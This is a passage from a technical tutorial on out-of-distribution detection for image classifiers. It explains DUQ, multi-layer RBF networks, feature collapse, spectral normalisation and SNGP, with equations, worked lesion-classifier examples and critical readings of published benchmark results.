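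## Training a network with a radial basis function output layer

The Mahalanobis detector measures distances in a feature space learned through softmax training, which separates the classes but does not explicitly require the images of a class to lie close to their centroid. With an RBF output layer, the distance to a centroid is the network's output, so training acts on it directly. Earlier RBF layers were hard to train because their centroids were unstable and their gradients became too small to learn from. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) revived this kind of layer in DUQ, which addresses both problems with a new loss and a new way of updating the centroids.

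### The output and the loss

DUQ replaces the softmax layer of an ordinary classifier. Each class $c$ has a weight matrix $W_c$, which turns the $d$ features into a vector of $n$ numbers, and a centroid $e_c$ of the same length. The output for that class is

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\lVert W_c\,\phi(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor $1/n$ turns the squared distance into an average over the $n$ coordinates, and the length scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly the output falls as that average grows. The output is 1 for an input at the centroid and close to 0 for an input far away. The network predicts the class with the largest output and uses that output as its confidence. Van Amersfoort and colleagues define this maximum as the model's uncertainty, even though a high value means that the input is close to a centroid, so users of an implementation should check whether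 a high score means high or low uncertainty.

Because each class has its own matrix, the network can ignore features that matter only to other classes. But DUQ's CIFAR-10 network has 512 features and centroids of length 512, so each matrix has 262,144 weights, compared with about 500 per class in a softmax layer.

The loss adds up one binary cross-entropy per class:

$$L=-\sum_c\Big[y_c\log K_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\Big]$$

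Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The logarithm of $K_c$ is the negative squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$, so the term for the correct class pulls the input towards its centroid, and the pull gets stronger with distance. The other terms push the input away from the wrong centroids, and the push fades as the input gets farther from them.

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the network can answer "no" to all of them. Softmax cannot give that answer because its outputs always total 1. But every training image belongs to one of the classes, so the loss never directly rewards low outputs for all classes at once.

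### How the centroids move

Gradient descent trains the feature map and the matrices $W_c$, while each centroid follows an exponential moving average of its class. If the current batch contains $N_c$ images of class $c$, the update is

$$\bar N_c\leftarrow\gamma\bar N_c+(1-\gamma)N_c,\qquad m_c\leftarrow\gamma m_c+(1-\gamma)\!\!\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\!\!W_c\,\phi(x_i),\qquad e_c=\frac{m_c}{\bar N_c}$$

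The momentum $\gamma$ usually lies between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, with equal numbers of each class in every batch, each batch moves a centroid a thousandth of the way towards the batch's mean for that class. One odd batch therefore has little effect, and a centroid takes about 700 batches to cover half the distance to a new position.

van Amersfoort and colleagues state that, with the network's weights held fixed, this rule leads to the centroids that minimise the loss. That is exact only for the term that pulls inputs towards their own centroid. The terms that push inputs away from wrong centroids also depend on where the centroids are, and they can shift the optimum. The pushing causes another problem too, since it drives the centroids farther out with every batch and they never settle. DUQ counters this with a penalty on large weights.

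With these changes, an RBF network matched softmax's accuracy on small datasets. Both reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and softmax 94.1%. Both DUQ figures are for training without the gradient penalty described below.

### A worked example

In the earlier toy lesion classifier, the benign centroid is at (0, 0) and the malignant one is at (4, 0). If both matrices are the identity, the two classes share one feature space. With $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, an input at distance $r$ from a centroid then gets an output of $e^{-r^2/4}$ for that class.

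| Position | Benign output | Malignant output | DUQ confidence | Largest output divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the benign centroid | 1.000 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| (2, 0), midway | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| (0, 2) | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.368 | 0.982 |
| (4, 9) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.982 |

The last column equals the softmax confidence of the toy classifier in the first section, because the ratio of the malignant output to the benign one is $e^{2(z_1-2)}$, the same as the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. Both outputs contain the factor $e^{-z_2^2/4}$, which cancels when we divide each output by their sum. At (4, 9) that factor is about one in 600 million, and it is the only sign that the input lies far from the data.

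Taking the maximum loses different information. The inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) both get a confidence of 0.368, much as lesions C and A got the same Mahalanobis score. The full vector of outputs differs between them, so a user should store it, or at least the largest output and its share of the sum. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

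### Choosing the length scale

The length scale $\sigma$ has a large effect on the confidence values. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the confidence at (0, 2) would be 0.018, and with $\sigma = 2$ it would be 0.779. Changing $\sigma$ after training would not affect the AUROC, because inputs would stay in the same order of confidence. During training, however, $\sigma$ determines how close to the centroid an image must lie before its loss becomes small.

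van Amersfoort and colleagues choose $\sigma$ without any OOD examples. They try values between 0 and 1 with the gradient penalty switched off, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images. This gave 0.1 for both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They concede that the best value for accuracy may not be the best for OOD detection. In a simple two-dimensional problem, accuracy did not depend on $\sigma$ at all, but the map of uncertainty looked right only for values between 0.05 and 0.5. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the classes are easy to separate.

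### The gradient penalty

A feature map can give clearly different inputs nearly the same features, as probably happened with the pacemaker scans. DUQ tries to prevent this problem, known as feature collapse, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^{2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives how fast the sum of the outputs changes as each pixel changes. The penalty is zero when this gradient has length 1 and grows as the gradient gets longer or shorter than that. A long gradient means a tiny change to the image can change the outputs a lot, which can make a classifier generalise poorly, while a short one means the outputs barely respond to changes in the image.

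A one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0,\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\rVert^2-1)$, penalises only long gradients. A network that gives the same outputs for every image has zero gradient everywhere, so its one-sided penalty is zero, while its two-sided penalty is $\lambda$ at every input. This is the argument for the two-sided version, but van Amersfoort and colleagues call it "speculative". They point out that the penalty does not affect sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient, so collapse remains mathematically possible.

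If the sum of the outputs rises at a rate of 1 with one input variable and does not change with a second, the gradient has length 1 and the penalty is zero. The penalty constrains the slope along only one direction in the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10 images.

The penalty can also be high where no collapse has occurred. Suppose the two features in the worked example are the inputs themselves, so the feature map loses no information. Each output is flat at its own centroid, so at (0, 0) the gradient is close to zero and the penalty is 0.997$\lambda$, almost the same as for a network that ignores its input. A penalty on the gradients of the features would measure sensitivity more directly, but it takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues estimated it from random projections, which worked on the two-dimensional problem but gave unsatisfactory results on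 larger datasets.

The case for the penalty therefore rests on experiments. The two-dimensional problem, two moons, consists of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident only on the crescents. Without a penalty it was also confident far away from them, and the one-sided penalty did not improve this. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members all generalised in nearly the same way. This comparison relies on coloured plots, each with its own colour scale, and a problem with two input variables is weak evidence for how the methods behave on photographs.

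### The original results on images

van Amersfoort and colleagues then tested DUQ on two pairs of image datasets. They trained one network on FashionMNIST and used handwritten digits from MNIST as OOD inputs. They trained another on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as OOD inputs. The AUROCs from 2020 were:

| Method | Clothing, digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
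| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio from a generative model | 0.994 | 0.930 |

DUQ clearly beat the ensemble on the first pair and roughly matched it on the second, where the difference of 0.006 was smaller than the variation between training runs. A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.942 on the first pair, close to DUQ's score, but that figure comes from an earlier paper.

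The part of DUQ that matters most differs between the two pairs. On the clothing pictures, the RBF output and its loss account for nearly all of the gain over softmax, and the penalty adds at most 0.007 to the AUROC. Stronger penalties made detection worse, with an AUROC of 0.932 at $\lambda = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than an ordinary softmax network, and the penalty raised its AUROC by 0.066. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within classes such as cats and trucks vary so much that collapsing their differences helps more in training. The penalty also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, while the ensemble reached 95.2%.

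In another test, closer to practical use, they mixed familiar and OOD images, discarded the least confident predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every remaining OOD image as an error. DUQ beat the ensemble on the clothing pair, even though the ensemble classified clothing slightly more accurately. The two performed similarly on the CIFAR-10 pair.

The weight $\lambda$ is harder to choose than $\sigma$, because accuracy tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises. For the clothing network, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters. It gave little guidance, because the AUROC on the letters was 0.946 at both $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, while the AUROC on the digits fell from 0.955 to 0.932. For CIFAR-10 they used no outside data and chose the $\lambda$ that gave the network the confidence scores that best separated correct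 from incorrect predictions on validation images, which a clinic would also have.

The penalty removes most of DUQ's computational advantage over an ensemble during training. It adds a gradient to the loss, so each training step has to differentiate through a derivative. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 21 seconds for softmax, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, compared with 105 seconds for an ensemble of five. The penalty isn't computed at test time, when DUQ was only 25% slower than a single softmax network. DUQ therefore saves computation mainly after training, which suits a clinic that trains a network once and then uses it to screen many photographs.

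### Larger networks and more classes

DUQ nearly matched ensembles on CIFAR-10 in 2020 but fell behind them when tested with a larger network. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test against house numbers with a Wide ResNet. DUQ scored 0.940, a softmax network 0.932 and an ensemble of five 0.967. DUQ took 3.5 times as long to train as the softmax network and was less accurate, at 94.9% against 96.2%. The paper introduces a competing method with a Gaussian-process output, which scored 0.958 with almost no extra training time. Several of the researchers had also designed DUQ, and they now described its gradient penalty as difficult to optimise and slow to compute.

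With more classes, training can fail. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not converge to a model of reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Even with this change, training required a careful balance of length scale, momentum and learning rate, and at first it worked only on top of an already trained feature map.

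The repaired version did fairly well once the whole network was trained together. Its AUROC was 0.887 for a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as OOD inputs, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.896 for a method that fits one Gaussian per class to the trained features. DUQ's results varied much more between runs than the Gaussian method's, with a reported spread of 0.063 against 0.016. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.714 on one OOD dataset, where the ensemble scored 0.519, and 0.733 on another, where the ensemble scored 0.844.

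*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods but left DUQ out of its ImageNet experiments because of "memory and stability issues". The matrices $W_c$ probably contribute to the memory problem. At 262,144 weights per class, 1,000 classes would need 262 million weights, and a network with more than 512 features would need even more.

The centroids are a plausible cause of the instability, although none of these papers isolates their effect. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a centroid averages over roughly the last thousand batches. With 128 images per batch, that is about 12,800 images per class for ten equal classes but only 128 for a thousand, so the centroids become much noisier. With a thousand classes, most are also missing from any given batch, and their centroids stay fixed while the feature map keeps changing.

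Unequal class sizes cause a related problem. *CertainNet* (2021) adapts DUQ to object detection, in which a network locates and classifies objects in an image. The number of objects of each class varies from batch to batch, so the size of DUQ's updates varies too, which hinders convergence. *CertainNet* changes the update rule and keeps outliers from affecting the centroids. It also replaces the gradient penalty with another regularisation term, which gave more stable results. The clinic could face the same difficulty if only a small share of its photographs showed malignant lesions.

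*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) keeps DUQ's output layer and loss but replaces the penalty with a constraint built into the network. The constraint guarantees limits on how much the feature map can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. This addresses the objection that DUQ's penalty still permits collapse, but it also restricts which feature maps the network can learn.

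DUQ itself is still used as a baseline. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, implements it with centroids of length 512, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the same values as in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Given the failures on larger datasets, these settings may not work well with many classes.

### Networks with several RBF layers

DUQ has one RBF layer on top of an ordinary network, so the layers below can still map different inputs to nearly the same features. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, stacked several RBF layers instead. Each layer has a set of centroids, computes how close its input is to each one, and passes a weighted sum of the results to the next layer. A clustering step sets the centroids' starting positions, and gradient descent then trains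 them along with all the other parameters. The last layer has one centroid per class and uses the same kind of loss as DUQ.

Simply stacking the layers makes the network accurate but useless for OOD detection. Training tends to leave one class without centroids in the early layers, so images of that class produce vectors of zeros. Training then places a centroid at zero in the last layer, which lets the network classify those images correctly. But an input far from all the training data also produces zeros, so the network assigns it to the same class with high confidence.

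To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues added what they call a depression mechanism. Each layer passes on a number $q$, which starts at 1 and falls when an input lies far from every centroid. If $h$ is the layer's input and $c_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the position and inverse width of centroid $j$, then

$$s_j=\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_j^{\text{init}}}\,e^{-\beta_j\lVert h-c_j\rVert^2},\qquad q_{\text{new}}=\max_j s_j\cdot\min(1.05\,q,\;1)$$

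The layer also multiplies every $s_j$ by $\min(1.05q, 1)$ before it computes its output. If the largest $s_j$ in the first layer is 0.1, the second layer multiplies all its values by 0.105, so even a perfect match there cannot restore high confidence. The ratio $\beta_j/\beta_j^{\text{init}}$ weakens wide centroids. In an earlier version without it, training produced a few extremely wide centroids that every input was close to, and $q$ never fell.

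A drawback of the mechanism is that gradients shrink with depth, because it multiplies by a number that is usually below 1 in every layer. The networks in the experiments had at most five RBF layers. A four-layer network trained directly on handwritten digits reached an AUROC of 0.95 against both clothing pictures and Japanese characters. For larger images, Khanna and colleagues used the RBF layers only as a classifier on top of a large pre-trained network whose weights they did not change. The AUROCs below use features from one such network, DINOv2, and list near-OOD results before far-OOD results.

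| Training data | Softmax confidence | Multi-layer RBF | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 / 0.903 | 0.960 / 0.976 | 0.983 / 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.892 / 0.932 | 0.952 / 0.975 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.791 / 0.863 | 0.902 / 0.968 | 0.948 / 0.989 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.678 / 0.730 | 0.788 / 0.926 | 0.838 / 0.963 |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that the RBF network beat softmax confidence in every comparison, but their softmax baseline looks unusually weak. They report a false-positive rate of 100% for it on nearly every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with these AUROCs unless many inputs had exactly the same confidence, for example because it had been rounded to 1. On CIFAR-10, another score computed from the same kind of softmax output reached 0.970 and 0.979, slightly better than the RBF network, though it did much worse with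 all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the more demanding comparison, and it outperformed the RBF classifier in all eight tests with DINOv2 features and in six of eight with features from CLIP, another large pre-trained network. In a test on CIFAR-10 with CLIP features, going from one RBF layer to four raised the AUROC only slightly, although adding layers to an ordinary ReLU classifier lowered it. For someone who already has a strong pre-trained network, fitting centroids and covariances to its features is simpler than training an RBF classifier and, on this evidence, usually detects unfamiliar inputs better.

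## When different inputs get the same features

A distance score can use only the differences between inputs that the features preserve, and preserving differences that the labels do not depend on does not help a classifier predict them. Different inputs can therefore get the same features, which is called feature collapse. It affects the Mahalanobis detector, nearest neighbours and RBF output layers because they all compute distances from the features.

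In a softmax network, the labels put few constraints on the features fed to the last layer. With three classes, the probabilities depend only on two differences between logits, each a linear function of the features. If the network has 512 features, the classification loss depends on just two directions in feature space. Along the other 510, the network can keep or discard information about the input without changing that loss. An RBF loss such as DUQ's actively pushes the network to move all images of a class towards one point.

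Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Anything that separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur or a face, will probably be present in a dog too, and the network never had to learn what separates cats from dogs. In a plot of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so some information about the difference may remain in other directions, but the Mahalanobis score still detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

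The lesion classifier could fail in the same way. If colour and border are enough to separate benign from malignant lesions, the classifier can map a fungal rash with a benign lesion's colour and border to the benign centroid, even if the rash's texture looks nothing like a lesion's.

### Whether an irrelevant change should count

It is not obvious that a network should preserve every difference between inputs. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from an occasional random flip, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. But that classifier would treat the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), even though 1000 is far outside the usual range of $x_2$.

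No training example had an $x_2$ near 1000. But if the feature map keeps only $x_1$, the input lies about 0.2 from the centroid of the positive class, closer than most of that class's examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a value this abnormal deserves attention if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but that the network can ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

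The training data cannot show which case applies. In them, $x_2$ made no difference between roughly −4 and 4, but they contain no examples near 1000. A blue cloth in the background of a photograph probably has no bearing on a biopsy result, but a lesion being ten times the usual size probably does, even if size made no difference among the clinic's 5,000 lesions. Someone has to supply this knowledge, for example through the network's design. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position, build in the assumption that an object's position mostly does not matter.

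Whether an input is out of distribution is a separate question from whether its predicted label is doubtful. The input (1, 1000) is out of distribution in both versions of the story, but only the medical version gives much reason to doubt the label. A feature map that preserved $x_2$ would flag the input in both. This is the safer default when nobody knows which changes matter, but it produces false alarms and can reduce accuracy, because the network has to represent changes that do not help it classify.

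### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, adopted that safer default and gave a worst-case argument for it. Inside the region that the training data cover, a model can rely on what it has learned. Outside it, the true label probabilities could be anything, and the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected loss gives every class the same probability. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the training region and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the learned prediction, the best overall prediction is

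$$p(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\frac1K$$

Suppose the lesion classifier gives a 0.9 probability of malignancy to an input that has a 0.3 chance of being a lesion. The formula reduces the predicted probability to $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=0.62$.

A model needs some estimate of $\pi(x)$ to do this, and Liu and colleagues argue that it therefore needs a good way to measure the distance between the input and the training data. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of that distance. The argument for using distance is looser than the derivation before it, because the formula contains a probability and distance is only one possible guide to that probability.

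Their distance formula is also odd because it averages the squared distance from $x$ to all the training inputs, which equals the squared distance to the mean input plus a constant. With equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, the point halfway between the two classes would count as the closest to the data. The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), averages the unsquared distance instead. If each class is a single point, the halfway point then only ties with those two points for closest. The definition is best read informally, as requiring uncertainty to rise with distance from the training examples.

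A deep network can meet this requirement if its output layer responds to distance in feature space and its feature map preserves distance in the input space. The second condition is a two-sided bound, also known as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For some constants $0<c_1<c_2$ and every pair of inputs,

$$c_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\;\le\;c_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse because it forces different inputs to have different features. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=2$, two inputs 10 units apart have features between 5 and 20 units apart.

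### Restricting each residual block

Residual networks, which include ResNets and transformers, offer a simple way to obtain such a bound. Each block computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$, where the skip connection passes the input on unchanged and the branch $g$ adds a correction. Suppose the branch never increases a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, so that $\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\le\alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert$. The triangle inequality then gives

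$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The skip connection carries the full difference between the two inputs forward, and the branch can cancel only part of it. The factors multiply over $L$ blocks, giving $c_1=(1-\alpha)^L$ and $c_2=(1+\alpha)^L$.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on the branch. The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the method computes an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of this norm, and if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$, it multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. ReLU units never increase distances, so a branch with one layer has $\alpha\le c$. For a branch with several layers, $\alpha$ is at most the product of the layers' limits. The estimate needs only a few matrix-vector products, so spectral normalisation takes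 far less computation than DUQ's gradient penalty.

The resulting guarantee is weak unless $\alpha$ is small. For ten blocks, the bounds are:

| $\alpha$ | Smallest guaranteed factor $c_1$ | Largest possible factor $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.95 | $10^{-13}$ | 795 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the features of two inputs one unit apart can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 units apart. A network can meet this constraint and still nearly ignore an input variable. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, suppose every branch adds half of $x_1$ and subtracts half of $x_2$. After ten blocks, $x_1$ grows by a factor of 57.7 and $x_2$ shrinks by a factor of 1,024, so the input (1, 1000) has the features (57.7, 0.98). The shift of 0.98 in the second coordinate is negligible compared with the training features' standard deviation of 57.7 in the first.

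A Mahalanobis score would still detect the shift. The training features have a standard deviation of only 0.00098 in the second coordinate, so the input is still 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. Even a weak lower bound can therefore help a score that rescales every direction, though it helps little when the score uses one length scale for all directions. This would work less reliably in a real network than in a linear example, because the amount of shrinkage varies from place to place and small variances are hard to estimate.

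A small $\alpha$ gives a tighter bound, but each block then barely changes its input, and the network loses much of its ability to learn. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a limit $c$ between 0.95 and 1 worked for dense layers. For the convolutional layers of a Wide ResNet, they had to raise it to 6 to keep the network accurate. With $\alpha=6$ the lower bound disappears, because $1-\alpha$ is negative.

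They suspect that the method measures the norm of a convolution imprecisely, and that other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, rescale the layers. The true $\alpha$ could therefore differ from the nominal limit. They also note that $\alpha<1$ is sufficient but not necessary for a two-sided bound, and they leave open whether some other mechanism preserves the distances. In any case, the theorem does not establish a lower bound for the network they tested on photographs.

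### Pixel distance and downsampling

Even a tight bound would depend on how one measures the distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness for a suitable metric, one in which sentences with similar meanings are close together. But spectral normalisation limits how far layers stretch the distance between raw pixel values, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.

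Liu and colleagues reply that the two-sided bound still usually leads to a meaningful distance. The upper bound limits the effect of small, meaningless pixel changes, and the lower bound ensures that meaningful changes affect the features. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because both bounds depend only on the size of a change, not on whether it is meaningful. A strict lower bound also conflicts with the purpose of convolutional design. If the network gives a lesion and a shifted copy of it exactly the same features, then $c_1$ must be zero.

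The theorem also requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions, a condition that the 2022 paper states and the 2020 paper omits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the 2020 image network reduced its features to 128 before the output layer. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 128 can give every input different features.

Downsampling layers are one place where the proof fails. A block that halves the resolution of an image cannot pass $x$ on unchanged, because its output has a different shape. Its skip connection computes a smaller version $s(x)$, so the block becomes $h(x)=s(x)+g(x)$. If two images differ only in a detail that $s$ removes, the skip connection gives the same output for both, and the upper limit on the branch $g$ does not guarantee that its outputs differ. The guaranteed $c_1$ for the whole network is a product with one factor per block,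 so a single downsampling block of this kind reduces it to zero.

One defence is that real photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, and a network can approximately preserve distances within that part even after a large reduction in dimension. This may protect the differences among lesions, but it is less reassuring for OOD inputs, which may differ from the training data in directions in which that data never varied. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". They aim for approximate preservation and tune the limit $c$ for each network.

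### A Gaussian process as the output layer

The output layer must also use the distances preserved in the features, which softmax does not do. The method in both papers, Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), therefore replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly a function's values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the kernel $k(z,z')=e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2}$, where $z=\phi(x)$. Before training, every logit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Training reduces the variance near the training examples, but the variance returns to 1 far from all of them.

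An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. SNGP avoids this matrix by passing the features through $D$ random cosine waves, known as random Fourier features:

$$\Phi(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wz+b),\qquad \Phi(z)^{\top}\Phi(z')\approx k(z,z')$$

The entries of $W$ come from a standard Gaussian and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and training never changes them. The logit for class $k$ is $\Phi(z)^{\top}\beta_k$, so the output layer is an ordinary linear layer applied to $\Phi(z)$, trainable with the usual cross-entropy loss. SNGP's image networks used $D=1{,}024$. With this $D$, the approximation is typically off by about 0.03 for two points so far apart that the exact kernel is zero.

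The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty about the weights $\beta_k$ as Gaussian around their trained values. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the trained network assigns to class $k$ for training example $i$, the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the weights and the variance of the logit are

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi(z_i)\Phi(z_i)^{\top},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_k(x)=\Phi(z)^{\top}\Sigma_k\,\Phi(z)$$

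Computing the sum takes one pass through the training data at the end of training. For a new input, SNGP draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussians and averages their softmax probabilities. This adds little computation because the network runs only once.

Suppose 100 training images share the same features and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.5. With the exact kernel, the variance is 0.04 at their position, 0.65 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. If the probability is 0.99 instead, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the variance at their position is 0.50. SNGP's variance therefore depends on how many training examples are nearby and how confidently the network classifies them, as well as on distance, and an input in the middle of a confident class can have a fairly high variance.

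Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) is the Gaussian-process method that nearly matched an ensemble in the 2021 comparison where DUQ fell behind. It also constrains a residual feature map with spectral normalisation, but it approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small number of positions in feature space that stand in for the full training set. Training fits these positions and a Gaussian distribution over the function's values there. The prediction for a new input depends on its kernel values with the inducing points, so the variance returns to its starting level when the input is far from all of them. With $m$ inducing points, the largest matrix has $m^2$ entries, however many training examples there are. The points are similar to DUQ's centroids, but they don't have to be class means.

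### Evidence that the constraint helps

Proponents' best reply to the theorem's weakness is that the constraint improves results in practice. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with each of its two parts removed. They used Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a BERT language model trained to recognise 150 kinds of user request, with other requests as OOD inputs. They report the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is also 1 on this measure, but guessing gives a score equal to the share of positive cases. The house-number test set has about 26,000 images and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000, so guessing scores about 0.72 if OOD images are the positives.

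| Network | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | User requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian-process output only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| SNGP, with both | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 0.880 |
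| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.862 |

The CIFAR-100 columns best fit the theory that a distance-aware output needs features that preserve distance. Neither part helps by itself, but together they raise the score by about 0.04 on house numbers and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The first column is much less informative because every modification Liu and colleagues tried, including DUQ and random dropout, scored at least 0.96 there, so almost any change to the ordinary network seems to help on that pair. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

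These ablations measure detection but do not establish that better-preserved distances caused the improvement. The image networks used the limit of 6, for which the theorem gives no lower bound. In the BERT model, Liu and colleagues normalised only one dense layer near the output, not the transformer layers, because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well enough. Spectral normalisation could also help as a regulariser. The ablations also do not show whether a stronger constraint improves the ranking of the model's errors.

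On the two-moons problem and a similar one with two ovals, SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the data, much like an exact Gaussian process. Without spectral normalisation, the uncertainty still depended strongly on the decision boundary. The 12-layer network in these tests expands two input variables to 128 features, so it avoids the loss of dimensions that undermines the bound for photographs. The decision boundary had more influence when Liu and colleagues plotted uncertainty from the predicted probabilities instead of the variance of the logits. For the photographs, they ranked inputs with a formula that uses only the size of the logits, so the image columns of the table do not test the Laplace variance directly.

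Other methods also build on spectral normalisation, including DDU, which fits a density to the constrained features. Discriminant Distance-Awareness Representation (DDAR) does not put a Lipschitz constraint on the network's blocks. It adds trainable prototypes, which are reference vectors in feature space, and the output layer uses the input's similarity to each of them. The prototype layer can also be added to networks that are not residual. Prototypes encourage the network to learn more varied features, but they cannot recover a difference that earlier layers have removed, because a cat and a dog with the same features have the same similarity to each prototype.

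### How much the features can reveal

Li and colleagues argue that this problem affects feature-based methods in general. These methods test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. The two answers differ when OOD inputs have familiar features or in-distribution inputs have unusual ones.

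To estimate how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar inputs from those of OOD inputs, then tested it on held-out examples of both. A real detector never has this information, so they treat the classifier's AUROC as a stand-in for the best that any feature-based method could achieve. On the harder datasets, even this "Oracle" could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible error.

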